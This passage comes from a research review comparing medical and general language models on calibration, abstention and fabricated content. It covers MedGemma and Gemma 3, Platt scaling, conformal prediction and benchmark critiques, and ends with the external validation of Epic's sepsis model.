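Here sⱼ is the direct contribution of component j, and its weight wⱼ is normally 1. They measured how accurate each component would be if it alone chose the answer, then compared how the two models ranked their components. Agreement was 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon, where 1 means identical rankings. The same four components ranked highest in both models on the definition test.

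They then froze both models and fitted new weights wⱼ to 1,200 labelled jargon questions. UltraMedical's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while the general model's fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. The fitting reduced the weight of one attention head in UltraMedical's layer 30 to zero. That head is among the most accurate at choosing definitions, but it also pushes ordinary words such as "tablet" towards the jargon label.

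Keng and Sun conclude that medical training amplified existing components instead of moving the knowledge elsewhere. Laubrock found something similar in general models, where post-training mainly changed the readout. But the method counts only direct contributions to the answer, so it would miss a component whose effect on later layers had changed. The new weights also closed only about half of the accuracy gap.

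The comparison does not isolate the effect of medical content, because UltraMedical differs from the general model in everything its developers did during fine-tuning, including the format of the examples and the training method. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version, but their models were not reliable enough to use. They found that UltraMedical is less well calibrated than the general model, but further training on any subject might have had the same effect.

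### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Testing one model before and after fine-tuning isolates the effect of training better, although the clearest experiments of this kind use general data. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on 200 profiles of invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They then gave it questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

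In the table, Brier scores are multiplied by 100, and an increase means that confidence matches correctness less well.

| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 |
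| Ignoring hard tokens | 53.8% | −0.7 | +1.9 |

LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, did as much damage as standard fine-tuning. Ignoring the tokens the model found hard to predict did little damage, but the model learned almost nothing.

The loss-adaptive method is Prashant and colleagues' own. They derive an upper limit on how much one training step can damage existing abilities, and its main term is proportional to

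learning rate × √(current loss)

An ordinary learning rate can do the most damage when the model is trained on unfamiliar facts, because the loss is high. The method divides the learning rate by the square root of the recent average loss, which keeps the product of the two roughly constant. Training therefore takes small steps at first and larger ones as the loss falls.

The Brier score rises when a model makes more mistakes, even if its stated confidence stays the same. If an answer given with confidence p changes from right to wrong, its squared error rises from (1 − p)² to p², a difference of 2p − 1. At 90% confidence, a 13.9-point fall in accuracy would add about 11 points to the Brier score. Most of the increase after standard fine-tuning could come from new errors made with the same confidence as before.

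The fall in accuracy does not explain the loss-adaptive method's higher Brier score. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which can add at most 2.6 points to the Brier score, but the score rose by 9.1. If the two measures cover the same answers, the model's stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little wrong with this model.

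A higher Brier score does not show whether a model has become overconfident or underconfident. Somers and Kim (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, report the direction for Llama 3.2 1B, a small general model that they fine-tuned on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam benchmark. Standard fine-tuning made the model more overconfident, but updating the weights only on questions it did not already know well enough made it more underconfident.

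Somers and Kim argue that repeating a fact does not make it more correct, but ordinary training raises its probability with each repetition. This is only one experiment on a very small model, but it suggests that practising familiar answers, a common feature of medical exam datasets, can cause overconfidence even without anything specific to medicine.

### Confident wording in answers to patients

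Patients usually see a model's words rather than its probabilities, so Doshi measured how often medical and general models make definite claims without a hedge. The test used 200 real patient questions, with three language models as judges. A claim counted as an overconfident assertion if no approved hedge, such as "might", "typically" or "see a doctor", appeared in the same sentence or the next one. The judges rated the severity of each overconfident assertion from 0 to 5, according to the harm it could do if the patient acted on it.

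| Medical model | General model | Change in average severity | Judges who found a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | +0.195 | 2 of 3 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Phi-3.5-mini | +0.255 | 2 of 3 |
| Med42 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.093 (not significant) | 0 of 3 |

Doshi attributes the pattern to the kind of training. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM underwent continued pretraining on biomedical text, which might teach a confident tone, while Med42 was trained on clinical instructions. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and OpenBioLLM also underwent supervised fine-tuning on medical data.

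The mismatches described earlier also affect these comparisons. OpenBioLLM shows the larger of the two increases, but this may partly reflect a more cautious style in Phi-3.5-mini, an unrelated model. BioMistral's increase is more informative because its partner is at least a later version of the model it started from. Med42's partner is also imperfect, since Med42 is based on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

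The judges often disagreed about what counted as overconfident. Doshi measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.27 for whether an overconfident assertion was present and 0.31 for how severe it was. Agreement was also poor on mentions of high-risk drugs, but alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for the other four categories of risky language.

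A different judge disagreed with the others in each of the first two pairs, which makes it less likely that one judge's quirks produced both increases. For Med42, Claude Haiku alone found a large decrease (−0.389). Doshi suspects that Claude Haiku favoured Med42's hedged style because it is similar to its own.

This score would not measure calibration even with perfect agreement, because the judges rated potential harm and not factual correctness. A true statement without a hedge therefore counts against a model. "Migraines last 4–72 hours" is rated overconfident, but adding "typically" makes it acceptable. A model could lower its score by hedging everything, including well-supported claims.

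The measure can also pick up problems other than overconfidence. One patient asked whether a gel would have worked if the infection had been bacterial vaginosis. BioMistral gave the same two sentences twice, including a warning that the gel is not recommended for genital warts, which the patient had not mentioned. The judges scored this as overconfidence, but it could equally be a failure to follow the question, which is a known risk of continued pretraining on raw papers.

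### Clinical questions across many models

A broader comparison gives mixed results. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions from eleven specialties. Their main measure uses agreement between repeated answers. Each model answered a question ten times, and they calculated the entropy of its choices:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers that chose option k. The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and highest if they are spread evenly over the options.

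The table compares the two medical models with general models of the same size and with two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 58.3% | 0.048 | 0.806 |
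| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Medical | 66.6% | 0.030 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 78.4% | 0.040 | 0.873 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Medical | 69.9% | 0.093 | 0.856 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Reasoning | 76.7% | 0.119 | 0.898 |
| s1.1 32B | Reasoning | 83.7% | 0.081 | 0.852 |

The smaller medical model was better calibrated than its general counterpart, but the larger one was worse. Both medical models ranked their answers slightly less well than the general models did. The medical models come from Llama 3 and the general ones from Llama 3.1, so the pairs are not matched. The figures also come from a run with more random sampling than the main experiment. The extra randomness made little difference to most models but lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and calibration.

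Testoni and Calixto write that medical models often appear overconfident, probably because of domain-specific tuning. Their results do not establish that tuning is the cause, and the result for the smaller pair of models is evidence against it.

Even the ranking of the two 70B models depends on the method. Testoni and Calixto also applied conformal prediction, aiming for sets of options that contained the right answer 90% of the time. OpenBioLLM 70B met the target, at 90.1%, with an average of 1.40 options per set. Llama 3.1 70B reached only 85.5%, with an average of 1.08 options, so by this test the general model was the overconfident one.

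Averages also hide differences between types of question. OpenBioLLM 70B was the most accurate of the ten models on questions about procedures and operations, at 71.5%, but it had the worst calibration and the worst ranking on those questions in Testoni and Calixto's comparison of uncertainty estimates.

### Questions about medical images

Studies of models that answer questions about scans and X-rays report some of the most striking calibration errors but offer little evidence about their cause. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four models for their stated confidence on 1,179 closed questions from three datasets. These are the models' average scores when they were simply asked for a confidence value.

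| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | Medical | 0.443 | 0.495 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | General | 0.327 | 0.564 |
| Molmo 7B | General | 0.277 | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 0.256 | 0.496 |

Du and colleagues compare LLaVA-Med with the general models and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. But none of the four models was built from another, and the best calibrated, MedVLM-R1, is also a medical model. Its developers used reinforcement learning, so the type of training could matter more than the subject.

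The AUROC scores are more worrying for clinical use than the differences in ECE. All four are close to 0.5, so stated confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, whether the model was medical or general.

General models can be badly overconfident about medical images even without specialist training. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight general models with 2 to 38 billion weights and measured confidence by the agreement among 20 answers. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points in all eight models. Qwen3-VL 8B was right 60.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 94.3%. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated than smaller ones in the same family.

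A medical image model could therefore inherit its overconfidence from its starting model. If someone fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on radiology questions and found a 30-point gap afterwards, the training would have slightly reduced its overconfidence.

Byun and colleagues also show why results for different measures of confidence should not be mixed. They used a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group. On closed questions, LLaVA-NeXT 7B had an error of 0.165 when they measured confidence by agreement between answers and 0.371 when they used stated confidence. For Qwen3-VL 8B, stated confidence gave the lower error, 0.180 compared with 0.214 for agreement.

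### Training a model to state its confidence

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration if the training examples contain suitable confidence values. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained two general models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to state their confidence more accurately. The method has four steps:

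1. Ask the model each training question several times and record its most common answer.
2. Calculate the share of attempts that gave that answer.
3. Work out how often answers with that level of agreement are correct, and use this as the target confidence.
4. Fine-tune the model to give its most common answer together with the target confidence, plus a little random noise.

If nine out of ten attempts agree, but answers with that much agreement are right only 70% of the time, the model learns to output 70% confidence, not 90%. When Steyvers and colleagues left out step 3, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on new questions from the training fields was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 when they included it.

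The training questions covered general academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. The next table gives the ECE of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on three benchmarks it was not trained on. The last column gives results for the model when it also learned to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

| Benchmark | Before | After confidence training | With comparisons as well |
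|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

On the medical questions, the AUROC also rose from 0.71 to 0.75, and to 0.79 with comparisons, which means the model more often gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from learning more medicine.

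The improvement did not extend to every test. On TruthfulQA, calibration got worse, although confidence scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73). Training only on comparisons raised the expected calibration error on medical questions from 0.23 to 0.27. A model may get better at expressing uncertainty in one form but not in another, so developers need to test the form that users will see.

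Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, applied confidence training to a model already specialized for medicine. They used LoRA to change 0.075% of the weights of MedGemma 4B, an earlier model in Google's medical family. The model answered each training question under four conditions, which paired the original image or a black one with the original answer options or altered ones. They sampled ten answers per condition and used the share that were correct as the target confidence.

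Their training loss combines four terms:

L = λ L_Brier + (1 − λ) L_anchor + α L_align + β L_KL

The first term rewards stated confidence that matches the target. The second pulls confidence towards 50%. The third makes confidence change as much as accuracy does when the image or the answer options change. The last keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

| Benchmark | Accuracy after training | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
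|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (used in training) | 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.219 → 0.111 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.445 → 0.243 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.617 → 0.257 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On the benchmark used in training, the model became far better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, although its expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly. On the two new benchmarks, ECE fell sharply.

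Most of the improvement on the new benchmarks could come from stated confidence moving closer to 50%, which reduces unjustified certainty without identifying many errors. A model that stated 50% confidence in every answer would always have a Brier score of 0.25. After training, MedGemma scored 0.243 on one new benchmark and 0.257 on the other. On MedXpertQA, the AUROC was still close to chance.

Even so, these experiments suggest that further training does not always make a model overconfident. The effect depends on the training examples. A model can learn to state low confidence from examples that include measured uncertainty, but not from exam answers that show no uncertainty.

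### Rescaling confidence after training

A developer can also correct confidence values without changing the model. A common method, Platt scaling, replaces each confidence value c with

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ac + b))

The developer chooses a and b so that the adjusted confidence values match accuracy on a set of labelled answers. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 70% of the time, the formula lowers 95% towards 70%.

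Byun and colleagues applied this rescaling to the stated confidence of their three mid-sized image models. The average ECE fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. The variant with equal-sized groups showed a larger remaining error, about 0.10 for both question types. Rescaling still worked much better than any of the prompts they tried, including one that warned the model it would be punished for confident mistakes.

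It cannot improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, however. When a is positive, g is an increasing function, so

if c₁ > c₂, then g(c₁) > g(c₂)

Platt scaling leaves a wrong answer at 95% confidence ranked above a right answer at 80%, whatever values the developer chooses for a and b. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so scaling cannot change it. For Qwen3-VL 8B's stated confidence on closed questions, AUROC was 0.600 both before and after scaling.

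In the invented hospital example from the start of the report, the model gave all 200 answers at 95% confidence after medical training and got 140 right. Rescaling changes every 95% to 70%, which reduces the ECE from 0.25 to zero and the Brier score from 0.273 to 0.21. But a hospital that reviews every answer below 80% confidence must now review all 200. The new values reflect how often the model is wrong, but they are all the same, so the hospital can't use them to find the 60 wrong answers.

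Changing the order requires further information about each answer. Byun and colleagues added a score h that estimates whether an answer is grounded in the image, by comparing the model's answers to the original image and to a slightly altered copy. They put both scores into one formula:

g(c, h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ac + bh + d))

With a grounding score added, two answers with the same stated confidence can receive different final values. On open questions, this raised the AUROC of InternVL3 8B's confidence from 0.614 to 0.742. The grounding score helped less on closed questions, where adding the gap between the token scores for "yes" and "no" worked better. For those questions, token probabilities seem to contain information about likely errors that is missing from the model's stated confidence.

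Byun and colleagues tested only general models, all of which were initially overconfident. The same formula could raise the confidence of an underconfident medical model, but a developer would have to refit it on that model's own answers. Their combined method got most of its benefit from 10 to 25 labeled examples and gained little beyond 100 to 200. The method is more demanding to run than to fit, because the grounding score requires 20 extra answers to every question.

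## Abstention, fabrication and accuracy in medical and scientific tests

Even if a model's confidence doesn't reveal its errors, a hospital might still rely on the model to decline questions it can't answer. Ordinary medical exams don't test this, because every question has a correct option. Three benchmarks from 2026 do, and language models decline far too rarely on them. But most of the models named in these benchmarks are general-purpose, so a low abstention rate in a medical model is not by itself evidence that fine-tuning damaged it.

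### Ways to test abstention

Researchers can turn an exam question into a test of abstention. For example, suppose a question describes a patient with a fever and a stiff neck, and the correct option is meningitis. They can replace "meningitis" with "None of the above", so that the model has to reject every diagnosis listed. They can delete the stiff neck from the description and add an option to abstain, which tests whether the model detects the missing information. They can also hide the description and show only the options.

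A model needs medical knowledge to reject every option or notice a missing symptom, but not to decline to answer a question that is hidden from it.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) includes the hidden-question test in its benchmark, MedQAbstain. The benchmark removes the right answer from standard medical questions and adds the option "I abstain", presented as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. State-of-the-art models rarely chose it, even when the question was hidden. A strong tendency to choose an answer is a more likely cause than ignorance of medicine, which can't explain why a model that is given only a list of wrong answers would pick one.

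RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, scores models on their diagnoses, their confidence and how readily they abstain from cases they cannot diagnose. Many models gave wrong findings with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

### How often general models decline

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for general models. Guo and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but no medical models. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult real cases in the journal JAMA that ask what the doctor should do next. The researchers replaced the correct option with one of three phrases and varied the number of wrong options.

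The wording of the abstention option greatly affected how often models chose it. On the journal cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Choosing at random would give 25%. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" in about 30% of cases, and all four Gemma 3 models chose it less often than chance. Comparisons between medical and general models should therefore use the same wording for both, because an effect of the wording could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of training.

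In another test, the models could choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every answer, or "I don't know" if they were unsure. The table averages the results over all 17 models. The last column is the remainder.

| Questions | Wrong option | "I don't know" | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| MedQA | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Journal cases | 71% | 5% | 24% |

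GPT-5.2 admitted uncertainty in fewer than 1% of cases. Only four of the 17 models chose the other options less often when the researchers added "I don't know" as a choice. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 chose wrong options 3 percentage points more often when it had that choice.

Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and abstention the humility deficit:

humility deficit = accuracy when the right answer is present − abstention rate when it is absent

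They report that the deficit generally widens as models get larger. But it can widen while abstention improves. For example, a small model with 30% accuracy and 20% abstention has a deficit of 10 points, and a large one with 80% accuracy and 50% abstention has a deficit of 30 points, although the large model does better on both measures. They also write that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, which conflicts with their results for "None of the above".

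Prompting the models to reason step by step improved abstention, raising the average rate by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the journal cases, which are closest to real practice.

Guo and colleagues argue that models tend not to abstain because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people find helpful. They did not test this by comparing models before and after that training. If they are right, a medical model built on a chat model could have the problem before any fine-tuning on medical text.

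### MedGemma and Gemma 3

One of the 2026 benchmarks, MedAbstain, does allow a comparison between a medical model and a closely related general model. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) builds it from 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most important fact, and one with both changes. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to select the fact to remove and to rewrite the question.

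Machcha and colleagues include results for Gemma 3 4B, a general model from Google, and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, but don't discuss the pair. The table compares the two with several other general models on MedQA, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The refusal gap here is the abstention rate on questions with the key fact removed minus the rate on complete questions, calculated from unrounded rates.

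| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Abstention, complete questions | Abstention, key fact removed | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 52.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.7% | 2.6% | 2.4% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 38.2% | 48.9% | 10.8 |

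MedGemma was more accurate than Gemma 3 but abstained less. When the key fact was missing, it abstained less in all eight comparisons, which covered two question sets, with and without worked examples and with and without step-by-step reasoning. The comparisons reuse the same questions, so they are not independent.

A more accurate model has less reason to abstain, so part of the difference could be appropriate. One way to allow for this is to count only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

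share declined = abstention rate / (1 − accuracy)

When the key fact was removed and the models could abstain, MedGemma answered 40.9% of the questions correctly and Gemma 3 answered 31.6%. MedGemma declined to answer 1.7% of the questions it didn't get right, and Gemma 3 declined 3.5%. MedGemma's greater knowledge therefore does not seem to explain the whole difference in how often the models abstained.

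But Gemma 3 abstained about as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones, so its refusal gap was close to zero. MedGemma's was close to zero too. On this evidence, MedGemma abstains less than Gemma 3 but is no worse at choosing when to abstain, because Gemma 3 had almost no ability to do so. The numbers are also very small. With the key fact missing, the rates correspond to 17 refusals by Gemma 3 and seven by MedGemma, out of about 705 questions.

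MedGemma's low abstention rate proves little by itself, because the rates of the other general models varied widely. Llama 3.2 3B abstained even less than MedGemma. Qwen2.5 7B abstained far more and was somewhat selective, but it also declined to answer 38% of the complete questions. Adding the option to abstain cut its accuracy on those questions from 54.3% to 38.1%.

Machcha and colleagues list MedGemma and Gemma 3 in the same family but do not describe how Google trained MedGemma. The comparison can't show whether medical text, practice on exam questions or some other part of the training lowered the rate.

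The test also has weaknesses that affect every model. The prompt states that only one option is correct and includes the instruction "make your best effort and select the correct answer", which discourages abstaining. Removing a fact doesn't always make a question unanswerable. MedGemma still got 45.1% right without the key fact when it had no option to abstain, compared with 52.6% on the original questions. The reported abstention rate is also exactly zero for all four GPT models in every condition, including those with no option to abstain. These zeros may be placeholders, so they are weak evidence that the GPT models never abstain.

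Human annotators reviewed 49 cases in which a question was incomplete and judged that an expert would abstain in 38 of them. The models they checked, all from the Qwen family, abstained in only five of those 38 cases (13%) and in two of the 11 that an expert could have answered (18%).

Machcha and colleagues conclude from this that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, because five of the seven refusals (71%) were appropriate. But abstention was appropriate in 78% of all the cases, so a model that abstained at random would do slightly better on average. Seven refusals are too few to show that these models can tell when abstention is appropriate.

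### Conformal prediction

A developer can also decide when to withhold an answer by using the model's probabilities. Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. Their simpler version works in four steps:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers. They used 30% of each question set.
2. For each of these calibration questions, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
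3. Find the threshold q that is at least as high as s for 90% of the calibration questions.
4. For a new question, include every option y that satisfies 1 − p(y) ≤ q.

Suppose the right answer had a probability of at least 0.15 in 90% of the calibration questions. Then q is 0.85, and the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If the first option has a probability of 0.90, the set contains only that option.

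The set should contain the right answer about 90% of the time if the new questions resemble the calibration questions. This rate is an average, so it can be lower for some subjects. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, OpenBioLLM 70B met the 90% target overall, but its sets contained the right answer only 86.2% of the time for infectious diseases.

The method can compensate for overconfidence. If a model often gives the right answer a very low probability, q rises and the sets grow until they reach the target. A small average set therefore means that the model's probabilities narrow down the options well, but not that the model is well calibrated.

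By this measure, MedGemma did better than Gemma 3. Its sets for the original MedQA questions contained an average of 3.39 of the five options, compared with 4.15 for Gemma 3. But a set of three or more diagnoses is still of little use to a doctor.

Machcha and colleagues suggest treating a large set as a signal to abstain. A strict version of this rule would answer only when the set contained a single option. The average size limits how many answers such a rule could give. With five options per question,

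share of single-option sets ≤ (5 − average set size) / 4

so the rule could answer at most 40% of the questions with MedGemma and 21% with Gemma 3. MedGemma's probabilities may thus support a more useful abstention rule than Gemma 3's, even though MedGemma chooses to abstain less often. Testing this would require the accuracy of the answers that passed the rule.

The benchmark's main conclusion about uncertainty is less secure. Machcha and colleagues report that offering an option to abstain increases uncertainty much more than removing a key fact. MedGemma's average set grew by 0.90 options when the abstention option was added and by 0.30 when the fact was removed. But adding a sixth option can enlarge the sets even if the model is no less certain. A model that guessed at random would need about 90% of the options to reach the target, so its sets would also grow by 0.90, from 4.5 of five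 options to 5.4 of six.

### Fabricated medical content

A model that doesn't abstain may invent something instead. Researchers often call this hallucination, but their definitions vary. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates, which includes ordinary mistakes as well as invented facts.

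They compared general and medical models on Med-HALT, a benchmark with two groups of tests. In the reasoning tests, a model has to judge a suggested answer, recognise when none of the options is right, and handle nonsensical medical questions. In the memory tests, it has to give details such as a paper's title from its number in PubMed, a database of medical research. The nonsensical questions are closest to the problem of invented drugs, because a good answer has to reject the question itself.

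The medical models PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca had hallucination rates of around 60%, well above those of advanced general models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues also used a text-comparison model to measure how similar each response was to the question and the correct answer. The best general models scored between 0.7 and 0.9, and the medical models between 0.1 and 0.4.

These results don't show that medical training caused the fabrication. PMC-LLaMA was built on LLaMA, one of the first openly available large language models, while the other models tested included reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. Kim and colleagues did not test LLaMA itself. They argue that broad language and reasoning abilities may matter more than medical data. The results fit that argument, but it does not imply that medical data does harm.

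The benchmark's main score also fails to separate fabrication from ignorance. It adds 1 point for a correct prediction and subtracts 0.25 for an incorrect one. If a is the share of correct predictions, the average score is

S = a − 0.25(1 − a) = 1.25a − 0.25

As Kim and colleagues write the formula, any response that doesn't match the expected answer loses a quarter of a point, so the score is just accuracy on a different scale. Responding "I don't know" to an ordinary question scores the same as inventing an answer. To measure fabrication separately, a test would have to score abstentions differently from wrong answers.

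Seven annotators with medical training looked for hallucinations in five general models' responses to 20 published case reports. The models had to put events in order, explain laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis. The table shows how much hallucination rates differed among three of the models.

| Model | Ordering events | Laboratory results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
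| Claude 3.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |

With differences this large among general models, the choice of comparison can decide whether a medical model looks safe or dangerous.

The rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about the type of error. The average overlap between their labels was 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, two annotators objected to the timing of events, while a third objected that the model had left out a gastric bypass, an omission that can mislead a doctor but is not a fabrication.

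### What specialist training adds to accuracy

Some loss of abstention might be acceptable if specialist training made a model much more accurate, but the gain is often smaller than exam scores suggest. In 2024, Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with the models they were built from and called the effect "limited" in their title. Testoni and Calixto describe the evidence as mixed and cite another 2024 comparison, by Dorfner and colleagues, whose title says that biomedical models "seem not to be superior to generalist models on unseen medical data".

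Testoni and Calixto's own results are mixed too. They took questions on six common specialties, such as cardiology and pediatrics, from MedQA and MedMCQA, and questions on five less common fields, such as clinical psychology and speech therapy, from free practice exams and mock tests. The averages below are calculated from the accuracy they report for each specialty, weighted by the number of questions.

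| Model | Type | Common specialties | Less common fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Medical | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 79.2% | 81.0% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Medical | 75.2% | 81.2% |

The smaller medical model beat its general counterpart only on questions from the two standard exam sets. Developers often train medical models on similar material, so its lead may partly reflect practice with the format. The larger medical model trailed its general counterpart on the standard exams and roughly matched it elsewhere. Neither comparison is matched, because the medical and general models in each pair come from different Llama releases.

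Which model is more accurate also depends on the type of question. OpenBioLLM 70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B on five of the six types that Testoni and Calixto distinguished, including treatments, definitions and procedures. On diagnosis it was less accurate, at 73.9% compared with 79.0%. A hospital could reasonably choose OpenBioLLM for help with procedures but Llama for help with diagnosis.

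MedGemma is the clearest case of a specialist model outperforming a general one. It beat Gemma 3 by 14 points on the original MedQA questions and scored 42.7% on AMBOSS, compared with Gemma 3's 33.1%. Because AMBOSS is a private collection, the gain there is less likely to have come from training on the same questions.

Even so, Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model with no specialist medical training, scored higher than MedGemma on both sets in Machcha and colleagues' tests. It scored 60.6% on MedQA and 50.0% on AMBOSS. A developer who started with Gemma 3 would have gained more accuracy by switching to Llama than to MedGemma.

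A different prompt could change the ranking. Machcha and colleagues gave every model the same basic instructions, whereas Jeong and colleagues tailored theirs to each model. Adding four worked examples to the prompt, for instance, raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy on MedQA from 47.8% to 63.6% but lowered MedGemma's from 52.6% to 50.4%.

Training a model to reason may also improve its medical accuracy more than training it on medical text does. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, DeepSeek-R1 70B, a general reasoning model, was 5 to 14 points more accurate than OpenBioLLM 70B in all six common specialties. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning training may not explain the whole gap. But a developer deciding whether to fine-tune needs to compare the specialist model with the best general model available, as well as with the model it was fine-tuned from.

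### Models trained on other scientific text

All of these tests concern medicine, and none measures calibration, abstention or fabrication in a model fine-tuned on chemistry, astronomy or materials science. The claim that training on scientific papers makes a model overconfident or less willing to decline to answer is therefore a guess.

Researchers could fairly easily adapt the medical tests to science by removing the temperature from a question about a chemical reaction, or the distance from a question about the brightness of a star, and adding an option to abstain. They would compare the specialist model with the model it was fine-tuned from on complete and incomplete questions. Numerical answers would make some errors easier to check than in medicine, because a calculation with a missing quantity may have no single answer.

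Invented subjects would need more care, because a made-up drug name usually refers to nothing, but a systematic chemical name describes a structure. If a researcher invents such a name by combining standard parts, it may describe a molecule that could exist or one that someone has already made. A model that discusses the molecule's likely properties would not necessarily be fabricating. A fairer test would ask for a fact found only in a real record, such as the year a chemist first made the compound.

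## Validation failures of clinical AI in use

Benchmarks use prepared questions, but a hospital needs to know how a complete system will perform on its own patients. Often it has only the developer's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. Cases from practice show what the developer's figures can miss, but these cases are weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning.

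### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies health records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict it. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that used facts in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The model's history is evidence about validation but not about fine-tuning, because it is not a language model.

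Epic developed and validated its sepsis prediction model itself, using more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

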